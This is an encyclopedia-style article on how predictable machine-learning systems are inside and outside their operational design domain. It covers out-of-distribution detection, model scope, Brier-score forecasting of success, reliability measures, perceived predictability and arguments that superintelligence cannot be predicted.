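# Predictability of AI systems inside and outside their designed operating envelope

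## Learned systems and the three boundaries of where they work

An artificial intelligence (AI) system built by machine learning works well under some conditions and badly under others. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions its makers intend it to work in, whether or not they are written down. The envelope might be dry motorways in daylight for a driving feature, or clear weather and a runway with painted markings for a landing aid. People who rely on such a system need to predict when it will behave acceptably, both inside and outside the envelope. Car engineers, aviation regulators and machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem largely separately, and they define the envelope's boundary differently.

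### Software that nobody wrote out in full

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. Aircraft engineers, for instance, start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and check the code against those requirements. Machine learning departs from this process in the later steps. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how statistical algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data, instead of people specifying and programming it.

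The most common form of machine learning is supervised learning. People collect examples and label each one with the right answer. A model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, produces an output for each example. A cost function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. After enough rounds, the developers freeze the parameters and put the model to use. The model contains no line of code that a reviewer could compare with a requirement.

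Developers accept this because for many tasks they have no alternative. A pilot on approach finds the runway at a glance, but nobody can write rules about pixel values that describe every runway from every angle and distance. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that engineers mostly turn to learning where they cannot specify the operating domain well. That same difficulty makes it hard to state afterwards where the learned system will work.

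Regulators have had to change what they ask for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. EASA had already proposed "learning assurance" in its concept paper of March 2024, under which the applicant shows that the data are complete and representative, that the training was sound, and that the model performs adequately on operational data it has never processed.

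### What a test score promises

The usual evidence for that last point is a test score. Developers hold back some labelled examples, run the finished model on them and count the correct answers. If the model gets 94% right, they expect it to get roughly 94% right on new inputs.

That expectation assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that the training examples, the test examples and the inputs encountered in use all come from one source, and that one example does not influence another. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often make this "closed-world assumption" for systems that they then release into an open world.

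Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested a neural network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on that figure is about a quarter of a percentage point. When the researchers brightened the same images in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The network and the correct answers had not changed, but the 93.7% figure was an estimate of accuracy only for images from the same source as the original test set.

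A test score is also an average, so it gives the rate of failure over many inputs but does not show which ones will fail. The same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, so even an input's presence in the training set does not guarantee a right answer.

### The operational design domain

A score holds only for some range of conditions, so somebody has to state that range. The written statement is called the operational design domain (ODD), a term from driving automation. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, first issued its taxonomy of automated driving in January 2014. That edition mostly referred to "driving modes", such as high-speed cruising or a low-speed traffic jam. The revised edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), uses ODD instead for many of the same purposes.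 It defines the ODD as the specific conditions for which designers built a driving automation system or one of its features. The limits may concern geography, roads, weather, traffic, speed or time. One example in the taxonomy is a system that operates only in daylight on a particular military base at speeds below 25 miles per hour.

The term operational design domain (ODD) was needed because a level of automation means little by itself. SAE's levels run from 0, no automation, to 5, automation on any road a human driver could manage. A car that drives itself without help inside one city centre differs from one that does so everywhere only in its domain. SAE International therefore pairs each level with an ODD and calls the pair a usage specification, for example level 4 in designated urban centres. Each ODD belongs to a feature, so a single car can have several. SAE had reworded the definition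 by June 2018. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, reproduces a version that replaces driving modes with environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent.

In both wordings, the ODD describes where the maker intends the system to work. A feature whose domain ends at dusk may still drive well at dusk, and it may fail at noon on a road inside its domain. The boundary marks a change in what the maker claims. Outside the ODD, as Hodge and colleagues put it, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold.

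Aviation adopted the term and split it in two. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions in which the AI/ML constituent, the part containing the learned model, must work. The ODD refines the operational domain by adding parameters that matter only to the model, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur caused by vibration. Its ranges may be narrower than those of the operational domain if the model performs well enough in only some of the weather the aircraft must face. In exceptional cases they may be wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model. The ODD determines which data the developers collect and what they monitor in service.

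EASA is still revising this guidance. On 3 June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which it said extends the scope to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

An example from Kaakai and colleagues shows how a learned component can have three different domains: the conditions it meets in operation, the conditions in its specification and the conditions its model can handle. An aircraft's flight envelope sets the allowed combinations of altitude and speed. Suppose engineers assign the takeoff portion to a learned component and specify speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the design was supposed to include them, the operating domain reaches perhaps Mach 0.5,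 and the specification was too small. The developers also find too few records of takeoffs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level.

A written operational design domain (ODD) can also omit a relevant parameter. If it lists only altitude and speed, a takeoff with ice on the wings counts as inside, even though a better description would exclude it. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" only for such data, and attribute most of it to an ODD with too few parameters. Even with a good list, an applicant to the European regulator must show that testing covered the whole domain. Stefani (2026) describes a fundamental gap between an ODD, which is often just a list, and a practical demonstration of its coverage.

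### Three boundaries on one map

Dario and colleagues, from Thales and several research institutes, most of them in Toulouse, set out to relate the vocabularies of different research communities to one another. They define three regions in the space of all possible inputs, which for a vision system includes every image a camera could deliver.

For a model that takes images as input, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of all images that comply with the written specification. The specification describes weather and position, but the model receives only pixels. To check compliance, engineers therefore usually need other sensors, such as satellite positioning, or a description of the ODD in terms of image properties.

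The training distribution is the statistical source of the training examples. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, or OOD. By convention, researchers treat the test images that come with a training set as in-distribution.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right. Guérin and colleagues introduced the idea and gave it an exact form. Write *f* for the model, Ω for an oracle that always gives the correct answer, and *X* for the space of inputs. The scope is then

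D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

Retraining or replacing the network changes its scope, even if the data and specification stay the same. Nobody can fully map this boundary, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input, and people who had those answers would have little need for the model.

Four cases show that the regions do not coincide. The first two come from Hodge and colleagues, who describe similar regions using the example of a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market. The detector may misread the sign or happen to read it correctly, but the maker did not promise that it would work on such signs.

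A rare European sign, by contrast, is inside the ODD, so the car must handle it. But if the sign appears in only a handful of training images, it is outside the training distribution or at its sparsely covered edge, and the model may never learn it. This difference affects who is responsible. An operator who takes a system outside its ODD has misused it, whereas a gap in the training data is a development defect that users will encounter even when they follow the rules.

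A model can fail on an input that looks ordinary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a frog from the regular test set. Dario and colleagues call this an in-distribution error and add that one can rarely find out why it happens. Hodge and colleagues suggest that one source is how developers choose training settings. They pick the settings that give the best overall score, but the resulting model may still have failed to learn a particular sign.

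The same set of photographs also contains the opposite case. At the strongest brightening, the network is wrong on more than six images in ten, but it still correctly labels one washed-out picture of a cat. That picture is far from anything in the training data but still within the model's scope. Researchers call this generalisation, and a learned system would be useless without some of it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

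Guérin and colleagues base their central argument on the frog and the cat. A device that rejects unfamiliar inputs would dangerously accept the frog and needlessly reject the cat. Much of the research on making neural networks safe aims to detect OOD inputs, because models tend to do well on data like their training data and badly on the rest. The falling accuracy on brightened images shows this tendency, but the frog and the cat are exceptions to it.

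To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and ran two network designs on every pair, for 54 runs in all. In 18 runs, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects that the network had no label for, which should be the easiest case. But in at least half of those 18 runs, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors because they were on familiar images. It missed more when the images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated.

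The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the experimenters mixed in. A system in service that meets mostly familiar inputs will make a larger share of its mistakes on those inputs, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a larger share of the mistakes. The figure shows that the gap exists, but it is not a reliable measure of the gap's size on the road or in the air.

A second objection is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. At the mildest brightening, the network loses about 13 points of accuracy but still gets four in five images right. Whether those images are OOD is a judgment call. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who showed that new images almost never lie between the training images in a geometric sense, so even routine test images require the model to extrapolate. On a strict reading, only the training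 examples are certainly in-distribution. One could instead call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. That definition is unambiguous, but it applies to a whole set rather than a single image, and it depends on the model, which the training distribution was supposed to be independent of. The model scope is better defined than the training distribution, though its edge is harder to find in advance.

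### Changes of appearance and changes of content

Covariate shift is one of the two main ways inputs can depart from the training distribution. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that developers train on daytime images and deploy at night. Pedestrians look different in the new light, but the correct label for them is the same. Covariate shift can also result from faulty sensors, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, or a training set that leaves out situations too dangerous or too expensive to record.

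Under semantic shift, the content of the input changes, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a frog. Yang and colleagues express this as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Dario and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover new kinds of objects, new attributes of known objects and unusual interactions between objects.

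A cat-or-dog classifier has no correct label for a frog, so objects from classes it has no label for are outside its scope. When only the appearance of a cat or dog changes, a correct label still exists, and the model may or may not choose it. Cases like the washed-out cat therefore arise only from covariate shift. Yang and colleagues report that mainstream OOD research concentrates on semantic shift, so a detector with excellent published results may have been shown to work only on strange objects, and not on fog or glare. The two kinds of shift are also hard to separate at the extremes. Guérin and colleagues ask whether their most heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog.

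An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model fails. Dario and colleagues treat these inputs as a source of in-distribution errors, alongside the frog. The 2022 paper had listed them as a kind of OOD data, with new objects and changes of appearance, although Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet co-wrote both papers. The altered image looks like an ordinary member of the training distribution, but no camera would have produced that exact pattern of pixels by chance. The later classification is more useful to designers because it discourages them from expecting a simple check of the incoming image to catch an attack. Dario and colleagues assign that task to monitors that watch the model's internal activity or its output. Under either classification, a successful attack lies outside the model scope by definition.

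### Where the map simplifies

For clarity, Dario and colleagues draw both the training distribution and the model scope entirely inside the ODD, though they acknowledge that in theory either could extend outside it. They place the training distribution there because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified, as safety authorities recommend. They limit the scope to the ODD because inputs from outside it should never reach the model, so the model's successes on them do not count.

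Their own data didn't all meet the first rule. They illustrate the framework with a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they took the training images, all synthetic, from LARD, a dataset of landing views. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, or about 64%, were inside the ODD. They met the rule by discarding the rest before training. If a team skips this step, its model will be trained on some conditions outside the ODD, and a check for unfamiliar inputs would let those conditions through.

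The written operational design domain (ODD) for the runway system requires clear daylight and excludes adverse weather, including fog. But the dataset records information such as the aircraft's position and attitude, not the weather, so the researchers could check compliance only against the geometry of the approach. When they later added artificial fog to test images, they counted the results as out-of-distribution inputs within the ODD, even though the written ODD excludes fog. How such an image is classified therefore depends on what the available sensors can verify.

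The aviation documents also don't require the regions to nest. EASA allows some ranges in the model's domain to exceed those of the system, and Kaakai and colleagues give robustness as the reason for a wider domain. The drawing omits the part of the scope that lies beyond the ODD. This suits a safety argument, in which the system is supposed to stop or hand over at the boundary, but it is harder to defend as a description of how systems behave. A system that crosses the boundary unnoticed keeps producing outputs, and whether they are right depends on the omitted part of the scope.

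## What it means for a system's behaviour to be predictable

People can forecast where a model is likely to succeed, even though nobody can map its scope, the set of inputs it gets right, before putting it to use. For many decisions, such a forecast is enough. A passenger about to cross the mountains in a self-driving car needs to know only the chance of arriving safely on that road in that weather, not how the car works. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed a formal definition of predictability based on such forecasts.

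### Predicting the output and predicting whether it is valid

Writers on defence tend to start from a different forecast, that of what the system will do. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a United Nations study of military AI, describes it as the system doing what people expect. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) also begins with what the system will do, but then explains predictability partly as how accurately the AI carries out its task. This conflates predicting the output with predicting whether it will be acceptable.

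Zhou and colleagues distinguish between two problems. The "base problem" is the system's own task, such as labelling a photograph or driving to a town. The "alt problem" is to estimate the probability that the result will be valid, where validity can be any measurable sign of an acceptable outcome, such as correctness, safety, fairness or response time.

A system's outputs can be easy to predict while its errors are hard to predict, and vice versa. Anyone can predict the output of a classifier that labels every photograph "cat", but predicting its errors requires knowing which photographs show cats, which is the problem the classifier was meant to solve. Zhou and colleagues use a similar classifier to warn that simplifying a model does not necessarily make its failures easier to predict. The reverse happens when a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants original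 wording and doesn't need to predict it, but does want to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade customers.

Different people need different forecasts about the same system. A pedestrian stepping into the road needs to predict a self-driving car's output, which here is whether it will brake. A fleet manager deciding whether to send the car out needs to know how likely the trip is to end safely, but doesn't need to predict how the car will steer.

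Predictability also depends on when the forecast is made. A forecaster that works before the system runs can use only the input and the circumstances. One that also sees the output has an easier job, especially when judging safety, because a filter can check a finished answer for abuse. But a forecast about a car on a mountain road is of little use after the drive.

### The lowest loss a forecaster can reach

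Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the average error of the best forecaster that somebody could build with given resources. For a system that keeps no memory between uses, the definition is

Q(p, E, F_b) = min over p̂ ∈ F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ].

The letters *i*, *s* and *u* stand for the instance (such as one journey), the system and the user. *E* is the distribution of these combinations, meaning how often each kind of journey, car and passenger occur together. *V* is the validity of the outcome, *v* is its actual value, and *p* is the true probability of each value. The forecaster's estimate of that probability is p̂. The function *S* converts the gap between forecast and result into a loss, and 𝔼 averages the loss over all cases. The minimum selects the forecaster with the lowest average loss from the family *F_b*, which contains every forecaster that fits within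 a budget *b* of data, computing power, memory, time or parameters.

The formula includes the user because an answer that suits one person may not suit another. If the system is GPT-4 and the user is Alice, *Q* measures how hard it is to predict whether GPT-4 will give valid answers to the kinds of request Alice makes. A longer version of the definition replaces the single case with the whole history of systems, users and results, and adds a time horizon. This version covers effects that develop over time, such as whether a person who talks to a chatbot for months will come to depend on it.

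Zhou and colleagues recommend a proper scoring rule for *S*, meaning a loss that forecasters can expect to minimise only by reporting the probability they believe. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect score is zero. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

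Without the budget, the definition would be nearly empty. A trained network with frozen parameters computes its output by fixed arithmetic, so if *F* contained every computable function, one member would reproduce that output, compare it with the right answer and forecast every result without error. Any fully deterministic system would then count as perfectly predictable, even though nobody has that forecaster.

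Zhou and colleagues illustrate the point with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average success of 62.5%. Car A does worse as roads become more winding, and an S-shaped curve with that one variable as input forecasts its results well. Car B is just as easy to forecast from fog. Cars C and D need both variables. Cars E and F show no pattern that curves of this type can capture, even with both. So Car C is much less predictable than Car A for a forecaster limited to one variable, but about as predictable for one who has both.

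*Q* therefore depends on the evaluator's resources as well as on the car, so two evaluators can honestly report different values. Predictability is also easier to demonstrate than unpredictability, because *Q* refers to the best forecaster in the family. One good forecaster is enough to show that a system is predictable with those resources, whereas a bad one shows only that its makers did not find the pattern. Forecasters can be people, the system's own statements of confidence, or separate models called assessors, which developers train on records of past successes and failures. *PredictaBoard* (2025) and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) apply assessors to language models.

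### Clear days and foggy days

Suppose a car makes half its trips in clear weather, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and half in fog, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 62.5%, like that of the six cars.

If the true chance of success is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The first term remains no matter how good the forecaster is.

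If a forecaster ignores fog, the best forecast is 62.5% for every trip, which gives a loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. That is barely better than the loss from always saying 50%. A forecaster who checks the weather says 95% on clear days and 30% in fog, for losses of 0.0475 and 0.21 and an average of 0.129. Knowing one fact about each trip removes almost half the loss, even though the car is the same.

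The forecaster who ignores fog is still perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual rate of success, because the forecast is always 62.5% and 62.5% of the trips succeed. But this forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. When each successful trip is paired with each failed one, both trips in every pair have the same forecast. The forecaster who checks the weather gives the successful trip the higher probability in about 71% of pairs, the lower one in under 2%, and the same probability in the rest. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its overall measure of predictability.

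If the operator runs the car only on clear days, success rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.048. This time the loss falls because failures are rarer, not because the forecasts are better. Someone who says 95% before every clear trip has no idea which trip in twenty will fail. Reports should therefore give the success rate alongside the Brier score, since a system that seldom fails earns a good score even when the forecaster cannot tell which trips are more likely to fail.

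### Uncertainty that no forecaster can remove

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected loss that is due to chance. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the bias exactly still has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and more data or computing power cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could find out, such as whether there is fog on the pass.

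The behaviour of the system and its users can vary by chance, and so can the judgement of validity, as when two people rate the same answer differently. Even a deterministic system can therefore have an irreducible loss if its human judges disagree.

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. The 0.129 that remains after checking the weather is irreducible for someone who knows only the weather. If every failure in clear weather happened at the same unmarked junction, a forecaster with a map could remove the part of the uncertainty due to those failures. An observer who finds no pattern in the failures therefore can't conclude that they are random.

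Some ignorance also remains however much data of the same kind an observer collects. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows the effect of each on its present patients and always picks the one it expects to work better, so its choice involves no chance. An observer with complete records of those patients wants to predict the AI's choice for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value.

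Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that the AI could be using, both of which match the records exactly. With blood pressure fixed, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time in the first model, while the rates are 40% and 80% in the second. The AI will choose treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second, and no number of additional records from the original patients can show which model it has learned. Observing the AI in other settings can narrow the possibilities, but whether inspecting its internals would help is a separate question.

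### The validity envelope

Restricting the car to clear days is a simple case of what Zhou and colleagues call operating within a validity envelope. They define the envelope as the largest part of the distribution *E* in which average validity is at least ω and the forecaster's loss is at most σ. If the operator requires a success rate of at least 90% and a loss of at most 0.1, the full service fails both requirements (62.5% and 0.129) and the clear-day service meets both (95% and 0.048).

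The validity requirement is needed because a system can fail often and still have a low loss. A car that crashes on every trip has a loss of zero for a forecaster who always predicts a crash. The loss requirement matters when the operator will tolerate more failures. Suppose a success rate of 60% is acceptable, provided that the loss stays below 0.15. The full service now qualifies, but only if the forecaster checks for fog, because passengers can then be warned before a foggy trip. The envelope, like *Q*, therefore depends on both the car and its forecaster.

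Because both conditions apply to averages, the word "largest" creates a loophole. Under the first pair of limits, the operator could add one foggy trip for every twelve clear ones and still average exactly 90%, although the foggy trip would be no safer. Zhou and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which the operator accepts a case only if its own forecast chance of success reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the operator refuses every foggy trip, including the 30% that would have gone well, which make up 15% of all trips.

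Those refused trips show how the validity envelope differs from the model scope. A foggy trip that would have succeeded is within the scope but outside the envelope, and the reverse is true of a clear trip that ends in failure. The envelope depends only on information available before the trip, so a maker can write it into a specification, for example as "clear weather only". The maker cannot do this with the scope, which depends on whether each trip would succeed, so the envelope is a better basis for an operational design domain (ODD).

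Choosing a system by its envelope can also mean preferring one with a lower average score. Zhou and colleagues give an example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents solved navigation tasks. The entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much less predictable, so a user who can turn down tasks might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

### Reliability, consistency, robustness and explainability

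Doyle and colleagues define reliability, in its narrow sense, as the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and note that failure can be predictable. A car that always crashes is predictable but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues use the term more broadly for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and they count predictability as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, where safety means limiting the harm that failures do.

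They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. A system that always succeeds is easy to predict, but two agents that sometimes fail can have the same accuracy even though one fails on a fixed, recognisable group of tasks and the other fails on different tasks every time. The operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails on, but can only guard against the second agent's failures by checking all of its work.

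Consistency means getting the same result from repeated attempts at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and compute (2r − 1)², where *r* is the share of successes, then average the scores over all tasks. If a refund request should be approved, an agent that approves it on three of five attempts scores 0.04 on that task, and one that always or never approves it scores 1.

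Inconsistency limits predictability. For a task with success rate *r*, the irreducible Brier loss is *r*(1 − *r*), which equals (1 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the consistency score. For the refund agent, no forecast made before the attempt can have an expected loss below 0.24. But a perfectly consistent system can still be hard to predict. The CIFAR-10 network that misclassified an ordinary photograph of a frog will make the same mistake every time it receives that photograph, yet nothing about the picture gave anyone reason to expect the first mistake. Outputs can also vary while their validity stays predictable, as when a brainstorming tool produces new ideas on each run and is still dependably useful.

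Robustness is the ability to maintain performance as conditions vary, and the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) treat it as a component of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by rewording instructions, renaming data fields or making tools fail, and then dividing the new accuracy by the original. By that measure, the car in the fog example scores 0.32 in fog. A second car that succeeds on 62.5% of trips in any weather, with no discernible pattern to its failures, scores 1 and is perfectly robust to fog. Yet its loss cannot fall below 0.234, while the fragile car's is 0.129, and only the fragile car has a validity envelope at the 90% level.

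Explanation usually comes after the event. When a delivery robot loses a parcel, an engineer may be able to reconstruct what led to the failure, but Zhou and colleagues ask whether anyone could have anticipated it. One sentence can explain every decision of a classifier that labels everything "cat", but predicting its errors is as hard as solving the original task. Holland Michel likewise distinguishes a system that does what people expect from one that does so for reasons they can understand.

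### The feeling of being able to predict

People decide whether to rely on a system partly by how predictable it seems. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire to measure that impression. Users rate six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner," on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether users have seen enough of the system, whether it seems consistent, and whether they feel able to tell what it will do next.

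In a first test, 200 people saw examples from a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers varied how many examples people saw and how random the sorting was, and the ratings broadly followed these changes.

The second test used a working program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as mishandling negation. Another 200 people studied 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Some saw only the decisions, while others also saw how much each word had counted, shown as a heatmap over the text or a bar chart. For two further groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

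Noise made participants' predictions significantly worse but did not significantly change how predictable the program felt to them. Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts containing the same information did, but neither improved the predictions. Across all participants, the correlation between how predictable the program felt and the share of correct predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

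When Schuff and colleagues controlled for other factors and allowed for nonlinear relationships, a stronger feeling of predictability was associated with moderately better predictions, and greater trust in the program with worse ones. Each noise group had only 25 members, too few to rule out a modest effect of noise on how predictable the program felt. The researchers suspect that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook that for knowledge of the program, which they could not do with meaningless shapes. If so, the feeling of predictability will be least reliable on familiar material. The study also tested only whether participants could predict the program's output, not whether they could tell when it would be wrong.

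### Whether a lesser intelligence can predict a greater one

Some writers hold that prediction must fail in principle once a system is clever enough. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its goals. Its steps are:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
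2. Suppose that a person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. So a person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition, and the supposition must be false.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge found that he could not write a story about a character much cleverer than himself. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, applies this idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so its programmers could not make it superhuman and still foresee its moves.

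The weakest step in the argument is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry points out that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at every move. This would take an absurdly long time and would not make the person a strong player. Arbital's version avoids the objection by excluding machine aid, and it applies only where perfect play is out of reach, which rules out noughts and crosses. These conditions amount to a budget in the sense of Zhou and colleagues. The argument shows at most that an unaided human mind cannot forecast every action without error, and it leaves open what people can do with computers.

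The conclusion is also limited, because the contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision. The proof allows for someone who gets 99 in 100 right and misses the one that matters. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. A system can also surprise people without being more intelligent than they are, as the misclassified frog shows.

More important, the proof concerns actions, but people often care about outcomes. Deep Blue's programmers could foresee that it would try to win and would probably succeed, even though they could not foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how observers grow less sure of a program's next action and more sure of the final result as the program becomes more capable.

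The entry supports the claim with a thought experiment. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that the move has a strength the observer missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So an observer can forecast the outcome well while forecasting the moves badly, provided the observer knows the program's goal and knows that the program is good at achieving it.

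Yampolskiy replies that many paths lead to any goal, and most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. Knowing that a system will reach its goal does not mean knowing what it will do on the way, and outside games the goal itself may be vague. This is a fair objection to relying on outcomes alone. A chess program only has to win, but a delivery robot has to bring the parcel without knocking anyone down, so a forecast of its success must also cover some of its conduct.

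Predicting a system's behaviour does not require naming its exact action. Bellot and colleagues call an agent strongly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out every action but one, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one. Weak predictability is enough for safety when the observer can rule out the dangerous actions. In the medical example, the agent was not even weakly predictable, because the observer could rule out neither treatment. That failure comes from missing information about what the AI has learned and does not depend on how intelligent the AI is relative to the observer.

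Yampolskiy also reports similar replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to follow economic logic in some respects, and the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This conclusion assumes that safety depends on foreseeing each action. Deep Blue's opponents could not predict its next move, but they could count on it being legal because its programmers had built the rules of chess into it.

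## How well success and failure can be predicted in intended use

Most measurements of how well a learned system's success can be predicted concern large language models. These models usually have no written operational design domain (ODD), so researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers, as a stand-in for intended use. The predictions can come from a person, a separate model trained to make them, or the language model itself.

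### People

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players forecast how well GPT-4 would handle various types of question. Carlini had noticed that many people spoke confidently about what language models could or could never do, and suspected that most of them did not know what current models could do. According to *PredictaBoard*, people did only marginally better than random guessing. The questions concern GPT-4 as it was at its launch, and Carlini warned players that later models probably behave very differently, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

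In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a model get some questions right and others wrong predict where else it will succeed. They call the rule behind these predictions the human generalisation function. They collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks and found that people generalise in consistent ways, which language-processing software can predict. The models' successes did not always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

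A stronger model can leave a user worse off if its success on hard tasks makes the user trust it too much on easy ones. Suppose the user gains 1 from a right answer and loses *c* from a wrong one. Using the model is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9. A user who has watched a strong model solve a hard physics problem may be more than 90% sure that it can add up a restaurant bill. If it gets such sums right only 80% of the time and *c* is 9, the user loses an average of 1 per use. The user would not have trusted a weak model that failed the physics problem, and would have added up the bill by hand and lost nothing.

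Later work gives little reason to think that people have become better forecasters. *PredictaBoard* cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues as evidence that human predictions become unreliable as AI systems become more capable. It also cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who read a language model's explanations supporting a statement could not reliably judge whether the statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated. Those probabilities contained the information needed for a good forecast, but the explanations did not convey it. In the restaurant-review experiment, Schuff and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a much simpler program.

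### Assessors that see only the question

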